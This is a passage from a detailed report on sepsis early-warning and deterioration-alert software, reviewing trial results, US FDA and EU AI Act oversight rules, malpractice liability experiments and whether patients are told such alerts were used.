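On the wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%. Hidden alerts marked similar patients on the other wards, so the researchers could compare flagged patients in both groups. This is a much stronger test than the comparison in the TREWS mortality study.

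| Care of flagged patients | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood culture during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

The visible alerts changed care, but clinicians often acknowledged an alert and took no further action. About six in seven flagged patients had no lactate test in the next 12 hours. Some may not have needed one, since qSOFA also flags patients who are ill for reasons other than sepsis.

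The effect on deaths is harder to interpret because the raw and adjusted results differ. On wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on the other wards. The raw difference was 0.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 0.3). After adjusting for calendar period and differences between wards, Arabi and colleagues found a 15% lower risk of death with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93).

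Both results can be correct, because in a stepped-wedge trial most of the patients with visible alerts are treated late in the trial. Suppose 10,000 patients have hidden alerts, 6,000 of them in an early period when 2% die and 4,000 in a later period when 4% die, for a total of 280 deaths. Another 10,000 have visible alerts, 4,000 early and 6,000 late, and the alerts cut the risk of death by an eighth, to 1.75% early and 3.5% late. This group also has 280 deaths. The overall death rates are identical even though the alerts lowered the risk in both periods.

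The patients in SCREEN became sicker in this way. On wards with visible alerts, 11.8% of patients had a COVID-19 diagnosis at admission, compared with 5.2% of the other patients, and more had weakened immune systems. Some adjustment in favour of the alerts was therefore necessary, but the size of the benefit depends entirely on how well a statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. Sensible Medicine criticised the published article for reporting lower mortality in its one-sentence conclusion without mentioning the raw difference or that the trial counted only deaths in hospital.

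The adjusted result also looks large for the amount of extra treatment. It implies one death prevented for every 206 patients, or about 143 in all. By the table's percentages, the visible alerts led to early fluids for roughly 330 more patients and antibiotics for roughly 370 more. Even if no patient was in both groups, the extra treatment would have to have saved about one in five of them. Some of the benefit could have come from closer observation, or from earlier antibiotics for patients who would have got them anyway. A real but smaller benefit seems more likely than the full 15%.

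Some outcomes were worse with visible alerts:

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest or collapse | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New treatment with a kidney machine | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| Admission to intensive care | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| Rapid response team call | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.04) |

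*Clostridioides difficile* is a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, so the increase fits the extra prescribing. The increase in kidney treatment has no obvious cause. The pandemic may have distorted these figures too, but there is little reason to accept the adjusted result for deaths and reject those for harms. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise blood pressure (relative risk 0.86, interval 0.78 to 0.94), and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several drugs. Intensive care admissions and calls to the rapid response team did not increase, so any benefit from the alerts probably came from care on the ward.

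### Advice about children who might go into shock

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a smaller stepped-wedge trial of machine learning in four children's emergency departments. The software predicted which children who were not yet in septic shock were likely to develop it, once on arrival and again after two hours, and gave clinicians the predictions as advice. Of 200,354 visits, the analysis covered the 1,331 in which staff were concerned about sepsis.

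The advice made no clear difference. Staff gave antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of suspecting sepsis to 39.0% of children when the advice was available and 38.9% when it was not (adjusted odds ratio 1.07, interval 0.61 to 1.88). The odds of shock with low blood pressure were also similar (odds ratio 1.12, interval 0.53 to 2.46). Both intervals are wide enough to include a useful benefit or a serious harm.

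The main outcome was also badly suited to testing an early warning, because it timed treatment from when a clinician suspected sepsis. If the software had led a doctor to suspect sepsis an hour earlier, and treatment then took as long as usual, this measure would have shown no improvement. The figures for shock could have shown such a benefit, but there were too few children to tell.

Clinicians called the tool valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial. Their approval is weak evidence of its effect on patients. In the treatment-advice experiment, too, doctors gave similar ratings to formats that led to different decisions.

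### CONCERN: showing doctors what nurses have noticed

The most favourable randomised result comes from a trial of CONCERN, whose display required no response. CONCERN predicts deterioration from how nurses monitor their patients. A worried nurse tends to take vital signs more often and write more notes than hospital policy requires, sometimes before the measurements look abnormal. The software turns these patterns into an hourly rating and shows it to the patient's nurses and doctors as a green, yellow or red icon in their patient list.

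In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show or hide the icon for a year. The hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

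The risk of death at any given time was 36% lower on units with the icon (hazard ratio 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.78). On those units 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% on the others, which NEJM Clinician calculates as one fewer death for every 250 patients. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower (hazard ratio 0.93, interval 0.86 to 0.99). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely (hazard ratio 1.25, interval 1.09 to 1.43), possibly because staff recognised deteriorating patients sooner. Rossetti and colleagues also report an 11.2% shorter stay, but their ratio of 0.914 corresponds to 8.6%.

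The trial's way of counting deaths may exaggerate the benefit. The analysis stopped at a patient's first bad event, so it did not count a death that followed an unplanned transfer to intensive care. If the icon led staff to transfer more patients who then died, the comparison would miss those deaths. Icon units had about 133 fewer deaths and about 58 more transfers than usual-care rates would predict. Even if all 58 extra patients had died, their deaths would explain less than half of the difference in deaths.

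The CONCERN trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any event. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a very ill patient, and if that patient later died, the trial would not count the death. Something similar may have happened at a British hospital after software began relaying abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, report that do-not-resuscitate orders rose from 99 among 2,139 patients to 135 among 2,263. Counting every death, with patients grouped by the unit that first admitted them (as in SCREEN), would resolve both doubts about CONCERN.

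CONCERN, like the first Epic model, learns from what clinicians do when they are worried, so it offers little protection to a patient whose nurse has noticed nothing. But it does pass a nurse's worry to a doctor who has the authority to act and may not know about it. It is therefore better seen as a means of communication than as an independent check.

### Notifying the rapid response team automatically

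RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey made the decision to call for help less dependent on ward staff. Its programme covered 11 of its 14 hospitals and used the Epic Deterioration Index, which rates a patient's general risk from 0 to 100. The designers set the red zone at 60 and sent alerts to the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

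Researchers at RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers studied 23,132 high-risk patients and found that the share who died fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). After adjustment for the patients' risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Most high-risk patients still had no such call, so notifying the team did not automatically lead to a bedside visit.

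This was a before-and-after comparison, so any other improvement in care over the same years would count towards the result. RWJBarnabas attributes the fall in deaths to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic notifications. The health system was reporting on its own programme, and its account includes no measure of harm to patients who did not need the team, or to others while the team was busy. The British study, in which deaths fell from 173 to 147 after automatic notification began, also had no comparison group treated at the same time.

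*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a stronger method to study the same Epic score. It compared patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. The study covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The intervention lowered the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

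At that hospital a rapid response call counted as a bad outcome, while the New Jersey programme was meant to work partly through more calls. An early call can rescue a patient but a late one can mean that ward care has failed, so studies that count calls or transfers without separating early from late cannot show whether staff responded well.

### Sepsis alerts in English hospitals

English hospitals introduced sepsis alerts without randomising them. In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025) studied the rollout as a natural experiment in four NHS trusts, which run public hospitals. They followed patients with serious infections between 2010 and early 2020, and compared deaths within 30 days of admission with those expected from earlier trends. The table gives the change in the odds of death, adjusted for those trends, the patients' health and the time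 of admission.

| Trust | What it introduced | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening tool | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital alert based on the same national criteria | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| C | Digital alert that also uses blood tests | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |
| D | Electronic records, with no sepsis tool | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.61) |

Mortality clearly fell only at Trust C. It had been rising there before the alert, so part of the estimated benefit depends on assuming it would have kept rising. The same is true of the estimate for COMPOSER in San Diego. In Trusts A and B, older patients appeared to benefit more than younger ones. The digital alert at Trust B did no better than the paper tool at Trust A.

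Honeyford and colleagues suspect that changes in how staff recorded diagnoses caused the apparent 27% rise in mortality at Trust D, and electronic records probably did not cause the deaths. If changes in recording can shift the result that far, they could also explain a 17% fall, which is a reason for caution about the whole method. The fall may still be real, because patients with bleeding from the upper gut, whom a sepsis alert should not help, showed no fall in mortality when the tools were introduced.

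Summaries of the programme describe its results more favourably. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues write in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* that mortality fell in all four trusts after digital screening began. But one trust used paper and another had no sepsis tool, and the crude death rate in the trust with no tool rose from 2.8% to 3.4%. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a promotional summary, reports a 14% fall in deaths among flagged patients without mentioning the trusts where the effect was unclear.

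The trusts' procedures for responding to an alert differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of requiring a response. Such a requirement achieves little if no staff are free to respond. In interviews by the same researchers, alerts seemed to work better where an emergency outreach team was available day and night and where staff did not have several competing alert systems.

### Does requiring a response help?

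| Study | What staff had to do | Comparison | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia display | Nothing | Randomised rooms | No change in event-free hours |
| CONCERN | Follow existing rules only | Randomised units | Hazard ratio for death 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Children's departments | Consider the advice | Randomised start dates | Odds ratio for prompt treatment 1.07 (0.61 to 1.88) |
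| SCREEN | Acknowledge and document | Randomised start dates | Relative risk of death 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93), with no raw difference |
| RWJBarnabas | Team notified automatically | Before and after | Odds of death 18% lower |

CONCERN is the main evidence against requiring a response, because it randomised units and had the largest reduction in deaths with the least demanding rule. The evidence for requiring one comes from Virginia, where staff were free to do nothing and patients did no better, and from Saudi Arabia and New Jersey, where mortality fell. The New Jersey programme gave ward staff the least choice about calling for help, but it had no comparison group treated at the same time, so its result is the most likely to reflect something other than the alerts.

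*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a Korean study in which responding to alerts was optional. Staff reassessed or treated 48% of flagged patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of these patients and 2.07% of the other flagged patients. This difference doesn't show that a compulsory response would halve arrests, because staff chose whom to reassess, and a patient had to survive long enough without an arrest to be reassessed. The observational result for TREWS has a similar problem, and COMPOSER's result can't separate the effect of asking nurses for an answer from that of the rest of the programme.

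The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute their results to the response rule. CONCERN gave doctors information they might not have had, while much of what CoMET showed came from monitors and tests the staff could already see. The whole team could see the CONCERN icon. SCREEN used a crude rule that flagged one ward patient in seven.

In SCREEN, visible alerts led to more fluids and antibiotics, and some harms also rose. This gives hospitals some reason to be careful about what they require staff to do after an alert. Requiring staff to examine the patient carries less risk than requiring them to treat, as Hart's dialysis patient in Nevada illustrates. None of these studies measured how much staff time the extra examinations took from other patients.

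### Trials under way

The University of Maryland Medical System began a trial in February 2026 that should show more about whether staff respond to a score at all. The researchers plan to include 150,000 patients at eight hospitals, according to the registration reproduced in Syfrah (2025). Units will display a sepsis score, a general deterioration score, both or neither, and will switch between these in a random order. The main outcome is how soon staff take vital signs after a score rises, which measures their attention directly. Comparing the groups should show whether a sepsis score adds anything to a general one. The researchers will also record sepsis diagnoses, time to treatment and deterioration events. They expect the main results after December 2027.

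*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a South Korean stepped-wedge trial that will test software for predicting cardiac arrest on general wards at several hospitals. Because the rollout order is random, staff will not decide which patients belong to which group, which should avoid the main flaw of the earlier Korean study. The research team includes employees of VUNO, a medical software company.

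Neither trial will compare different response rules for the same alert. A health system could do so by installing one sepsis model everywhere and randomly assigning its wards to a passive icon, a required bedside assessment or an automatic call to the rapid response team. It would need to count all deaths, unnecessary antibiotics and the hours staff spent on false alerts. Hospitals already choose between these rules when they install an alert, so the trial would mostly require them to accept a random assignment temporarily.

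## What regulators require so that clinicians can judge an alert

US law exempts decision support software from medical device rules only if clinicians can check the basis of its advice themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers sepsis alerts unable to meet this condition because the decision is too urgent. Many hospitals nevertheless use sepsis software that the FDA has never reviewed. The European Union's AI Act will require that staff can disregard a high-risk system's output, but lawmakers have postponed those duties to 2027 and 2028. None of these rules ensures that clinicians who are allowed to override an alert have the time, information and authority to do it well.

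### The four conditions for exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, or makes recommendations about them.
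4. It enables that professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't primarily rely on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. It is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance is not legally binding, though the four conditions are.

Whether a sepsis alert meets the first condition can depend on how often its inputs are measured. A single laboratory result or blood pressure reading counts as medical information, but repeated measurements can count as a pattern. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect deterioration. A sepsis model that follows hourly vital signs would therefore probably fail the condition, while one that uses occasional readings might meet it. Clinicians often ask for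 trends, so a tool that interprets them may be more helpful but also more likely to need FDA review.

The second condition is easier to meet, because test results, symptoms and age are all medical information. The FDA also expects well-accepted sources to support the relevance of each input. That could be a problem for a system like CONCERN, which uses how often nurses write notes as an input.

Under the third condition, the FDA does not exempt software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive, and a sepsis alert points to one diagnosis. But since January 2026 the agency has said it will not enforce device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An official said at a public briefing in March that a single risk score can qualify (transcript, FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A sepsis score could fail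 the third condition and still avoid enforcement, but only if it met the fourth.

### Too little time to check

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Its examples of regulated devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a clinician.

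The agency bases this partly on automation bias. It distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because no prompt appeared. It also states that the bias increases when people must act urgently, citing only a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The claim is plausible, but studies of clinicians working under time pressure would better support a rule about hospitals.

In earlier guidance, the FDA considered urgency under the third condition. The 6 January version, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes as superseding guidance from 2022, moved it to the fourth. The 29 January version deleted leftover references to urgency under the third. The new leniency covers software that fails only the third condition, so if urgency still belonged there, the developer of an urgent sepsis score could have argued that the leniency applied.

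At the March briefing, the FDA official said that sending alerts or being used in acute care does not automatically make software a device. He said that a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours fails the fourth condition, but that not every 24-hour prediction does. A developer might therefore argue that a sepsis score meant for a daily ward round is not urgent. The FDA's sepsis example makes this argument weak for any tool that sends an alert.

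The FDA's reasoning fits some patients better than others. Septic shock leaves little time for checking, but the treatment guidelines allow three hours for a stable patient with possible sepsis, which is often enough to examine the patient and repeat a test. That may still be too little time for a busy emergency doctor to study how a model works.

### What the software should show

For software that seeks the exemption, the FDA recommends four kinds of information. The right-hand column applies them to sepsis.

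| FDA recommendation | What a clinician would learn about a sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Whether it is meant for, say, intensive care or children |
| Inputs, how staff should obtain them and the quality needed | Whether it uses antibiotic orders, which may reflect a doctor's existing suspicion |
| How developers built and tested it, in plain language | How often its alerts were right, and in which patients |
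| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | Whether the score relies on an estimated lactate |

Only the last row concerns how reliable the score is for an individual patient. The FDA suggests that showing what is known and unknown about a patient can help clinicians judge a recommendation's strengths and limits. It does not ask for a range around the score or a calibrated probability. It also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid information overload, which one clinician complained about in the SepsisLab prototype.

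Software must explain its advice well to qualify for the exemption, but a good explanation is not enough for an urgent tool such as a sepsis alert. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time, but the software still fails the fourth condition because it does not adequately disclose its inputs or the variables that most influenced its advice.

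### The tools the FDA has authorised

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, became the first authorised AI tool for sepsis on 2 April 2024. It went through the De Novo process, which is for kinds of device with no authorised predecessor. According to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a doctor orders it like a laboratory test rather than receiving it as an alert. It is ordered once, for a patient who already has a blood culture order because of suspected sepsis.

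The software needs 12 measurements and can estimate 10 others if they are missing. While it waits, the screen lists the tests still to order. If a required result has not arrived after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result". Otherwise it shows a score from 0 to 100, a risk category, and which measurements raised the score, lowered it or were unavailable. This display is close to what the FDA recommends for exempt software.

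The category names are less helpful. The table combines results that the summary reports separately for patients who became septic before the score was ready and those who became septic afterward.

| Category | Score | Meaning given to users | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–12.2 | Sepsis unlikely | 7 of 232 (3%) |
| Medium | 12.2–30.6 | Sepsis possible | 20 of 157 (13%) |
| High | 30.6–87.2 | Sepsis likely | 101 of 276 (37%) |
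| Very high | 87.2–100 | Sepsis very likely | 23 of 33 (70%) |

Nearly two-thirds of the patients in the "sepsis likely" category did not have sepsis. The labelling warns that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, but the word "likely" would still mislead a doctor who took it at face value. The categories separate patients well, so showing the percentages beside them would solve much of the problem. Also, 99 of the 151 septic patients had developed sepsis before the score was ready, so the tool more often helped diagnose sepsis than predict it.

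The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis flag on 30 April 2026. This was the first clearance for an AI system that monitors patients continuously for sepsis, according to MedCity News (2026). The company used the 510(k) process, in which a developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case the ImmunoScore. But the ImmunoScore assesses patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, whereas Bayesian's software is cleared to screen all adults in acute care, with a few exceptions such as maternity patients.

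Bayesian missed one of its own targets, which was to show with 95% confidence that the flag caught more than 80% of septic cases. To meet the target, the flag would have had to catch about 198 of the 233 cases in the study, 13 more than it did. The clearance summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, says the "totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags, supported clearance instead. The summary fairly points out that sepsis is rarer among these patients than among the ImmunoScore's, but a clinician still has to deal with about seven or eight false flags for each correct one.

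The FDA summary of Bayesian's clearance relies on a validation study that did not test whether the flag saves lives. Medical Device Network reported instead that the company won clearance through a separate, earlier study that linked quick responses to lower mortality. Bayesian also tested whether users understood the software, and it must monitor the software's performance after launch and report it to users. The summary gives no figures on how well clinicians distinguished correct flags from false ones.

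The FDA has also cleared a laboratory test from Cytovale that assesses sepsis risk from the physical properties of blood cells. The test's latest clearance in the 510k Database is from November 2025. It belongs to a separate device category.

### Why unauthorised tools are still in use

Many other sepsis tools have operated as general decision support, without FDA review, MedCity News reports. Epic's is one of them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. This classification treats the tools as aids to a clinician's judgement, but the FDA's sepsis example contradicts it for software that sends alerts.

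Hospitals have had little reason to fear enforcement. *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations* (2024) found no public record of the FDA acting against a hospital for using uncleared sepsis software, or of a hospital switching it off over compliance concerns. No commercial system had clearance at the time of the study, so a hospital would have had to give up its alerts to comply. Hospitals can now switch to one of the two systems authorised since then, but switching costs money and these systems also raise many false alarms.

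Bobby Reddy Jr., chief executive of Prenosis, told MedTech Dive that some companies were breaking the rules by selling AI products without authorisation. He has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but his complaint fits the FDA's interpretation of the rules.

### The US transparency rule

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, requires companies whose electronic records software is certified under the government's programme to give users information about predictive tools, whether or not the tools are medical devices. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

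Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule covers technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify or recommend. Developers who choose to offer such tools must supply "source attributes", which include the tool's intended use, unsuitable uses, and training and test data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives a deadline of 31 December 2024. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

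The duty covers tools that developers supply as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). It therefore seems to cover Epic's sepsis model, which comes with Epic's record system, but probably not a model that a hospital builds for itself, as Duke did.

This information is more useful to the committee that chooses a model and its threshold than to a nurse responding to a new alert. The nurse could learn that the developers trained the model on adults, but not whether today's score is reliable for an 80-year-old on dialysis. Clinicians may also never open a linked page, since those at Johns Hopkins rarely had time even for explanations on the alert page.

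ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, has proposed ending the requirement. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes a plan to "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the requirement to a nutrition label.

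The lack of demonstrated benefit is a weakness, but removing the information would make it harder for hospitals to question a vendor's claims, and Michigan's validation of the Epic model showed why they need to. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the removal would take effect only with a final rule. It was still a proposal in August 2026, so the requirement remained in force.

### A voluntary guide for hospitals

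The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, publishes a guide to evaluating sepsis software. Hospitals do not have to follow it. Unlike the transparency rule, the guide covers what happens after an alert, including whether a clinician confirms the alert within three hours and then starts treatment.

Those measures are useful but one-sided, because a hospital could improve its confirmation rate by confirming more false alerts. It also needs to count how often staff correctly dismiss false alerts.

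The coalition also issued broader guidance in 2025 with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. It classifies unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as patient safety events, according to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026). The case of Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient after a sepsis alert, could qualify as a near miss. Reporting it would let the hospital fix the protocol before another patient was at risk.

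### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European device law covers clinical decision support software. *Developing Clinical Decision (Support) Systems Combining the Scientific and Regulatory Perspective* explains that this software needs approval from an independent body if it is in class II or above. AI that needs this approval as a medical device also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

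The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The later date would therefore apply to most sepsis alerts. The earlier date might apply to a tool that decides whom an emergency department sees first, because the list of sensitive uses includes emergency patient triage.

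Article 14 goes further than the FDA's fourth condition because it covers the power to reject an output as well as the information needed to judge it. But being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. In the experiment with 228 doctors, experienced specialists with no time limit still gave up good treatments after a wrong warning.

### Can clinicians use the right to override?

In practice, only some clinicians can make the final decision about an alert, although almost every hospital says that its clinicians do. Nurses at Duke could not close a high-risk case themselves, and some nurses surveyed by National Nurses United could not override an algorithm at all. Article 26 could help such nurses in Europe, but only if the hospital gives the oversight role to them and not to a manager.

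The rules also concern the software's output, but the pressure to follow an alert often comes from a protocol or a senior colleague, as it did for Hart. A law that lets staff disregard an alert gives little protection to a nurse whose employer can discipline them for departing from the protocol it triggers.

Doctors at Johns Hopkins could override alerts in practice, since they dismissed most of the ones they evaluated. They dismissed 75% of false alerts and 29% of correct ones, and the size of that gap is a good test of human oversight. If a hospital's staff dismissed 50% of both kinds, they would be free to override alerts, but their review would not help separate false alerts from correct ones.

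Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance calls for this comparison. The FDA notes that developers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can review a recommendation independently, but its official at the March briefing had no specific tests to recommend. This comparison would be an obvious test to use.

### Liability for a wrong decision

A US patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused harm. Dismissing a correct alert is therefore not negligent in itself. A doctor who examined the patient and had good reasons to doubt sepsis has a much stronger defence than one who closed the alert unread. To prove causation, the patient must show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. This is hard for stable patients because the evidence on short delays is weak.

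Following a false alert is not automatically a defence either. The software's advice would not make it reasonable for a nurse to give two litres of fluid to a patient with an obvious dialysis catheter. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, because departing from standard care exposes them to liability if the patient is harmed.

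Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting a correct warning is legally riskier for a clinician than receiving none. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 73% when AI had found the bleed. For lung cancer, the figures were 65% and 79%.

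Some participants also learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. This cut support for the patient in the brain bleed case from 73% to 49%, but made no significant difference in the cancer case. A much larger share of sepsis alerts is usually false, so a doctor who dismissed a correct one would have good reason to show the jury the hospital's own false alarm rate.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Treating suspected sepsis with antibiotics is standard care, so these results suggest that jurors would be fairly lenient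 towards a doctor who followed a false alert.

Neither experiment concerned sepsis, and the participants read short descriptions instead of hearing evidence and deliberating as a jury. Still, both results give doctors a reason to confirm doubtful alerts, as does the SEP-1 quality measure. Some doctors at Duke feared that a recorded call about a septic patient would be used against them. A hospital that wants doctors to dismiss alerts they think are wrong could let them record what they found at the bedside and when they will check the patient again. This record would also give them better evidence in court than a click on "dismiss" alone.

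## Whether patients should be told that an alert was used

Patients often don't know that sepsis prediction software exists. Hospitals have tended to treat prediction tools as routine equipment and say nothing about them, while most people in surveys want to be told about AI that affects their care. Few ethicists support requiring a patient's permission before a sepsis alert can run. The case is stronger for giving patients a short general notice, an honest answer if they ask, and a full account if the alert played a part in harm.

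### Hospitals that said nothing

*An invisible hand* (Robbins and Brodwin, 2020), an investigation for the health news site STAT, found that prominent US hospitals were using software to predict which patients would deteriorate, return to hospital or die, often without telling them. Oregon Health & Science University ran one such tool, which looked for sepsis, on most of its adult inpatients without telling them. The university's chief technology and data officer compared it with collecting vital signs, which is also part of ordinary care. The comparison is weak in one respect, because patients can see a nurse putting on a blood pressure cuff but can't see the software running.

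The university told STAT that the tool had covered 18,000 patients and flagged 1,659, and that nurses were concerned about 210 of those. The tool's effect on deaths and length of stay was inconclusive.

Doctors elsewhere said that talking about software would take time away from things patients can act on. Karyn Baum, who led the introduction of a discharge-planning tool at M Health Fairview in Minnesota, said she saw the tool like an X-ray, and she wouldn't tell a patient that an X-ray had decided they could go home. Others pointed out that doctors make the decisions and never list every guideline and data source behind them. Hospitals also argued that the tools were part of their operations, not research, so they didn't need the consent that research requires. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, replied that no clear line separates the two. Even if the hospitals were right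 that research rules don't apply, patients may have other reasons to want to know.

At Parkland Hospital in Dallas, orthopaedics clinicians explained a tool that predicts death within 48 hours and asked patients to agree to its use. Such conversations are therefore possible, though probably harder in a crowded emergency department.

STAT also asked four people who had been seriously ill for their views on disclosure. Katy Grainger, who lost her lower legs and seven fingertips to sepsis, would have supported the use of a sepsis algorithm if her clinicians did not rely on it too heavily, but she would not have wanted to be told about it. She worried that it might have missed her sepsis because she was 52 and healthy when she fell ill. Two people who had been treated for cancer also preferred not to know. Paul Conway, who had received a kidney transplant, insisted that patients should be told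 and had no sympathy for professionals who feared patients' questions.

There seems to be no recent count of hospitals that tell patients about sepsis alerts. In 2025 guidance, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI asked hospitals to develop a way of telling patients and families about AI tools, and to obtain consent where relevant. This leaves each hospital to decide what to do about its sepsis alerts, and many may not have considered the question. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* cites a 2025 survey in which only a little over half of health care organisations had a formal approval process for new AI.

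### What patients say they want

General surveys show strong demand for disclosure. Platt, Nong and colleagues surveyed 2,021 US adults in 2023 for *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024). About 63% said it was "very true" that being notified mattered to them, and only 5% said it did not matter. People over 60, who are more likely to develop sepsis, cared more than people under 30.

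In a June 2026 Pew survey, at least eight in ten adults also wanted their provider to tell them about AI that can directly affect medical decisions (*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Becker's *Patients want a say over AI in their care* puts the figure for diagnosis, the use closest to a sepsis alert, at 81%. In Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, 46% of the 3,488 respondents were unsure whether anyone had used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say over it. Openness to AI in care may also be falling. In a poll by Ohio State's medical centre, 42% were open to it, down from 52% in 2024, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026).

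These surveys were about AI in general, so respondents may have imagined a machine making the diagnosis rather than an alert that prompts a nurse to check on them. Respondents could also say yes to more information without having to weigh the time that each explanation takes from other work in an emergency department.

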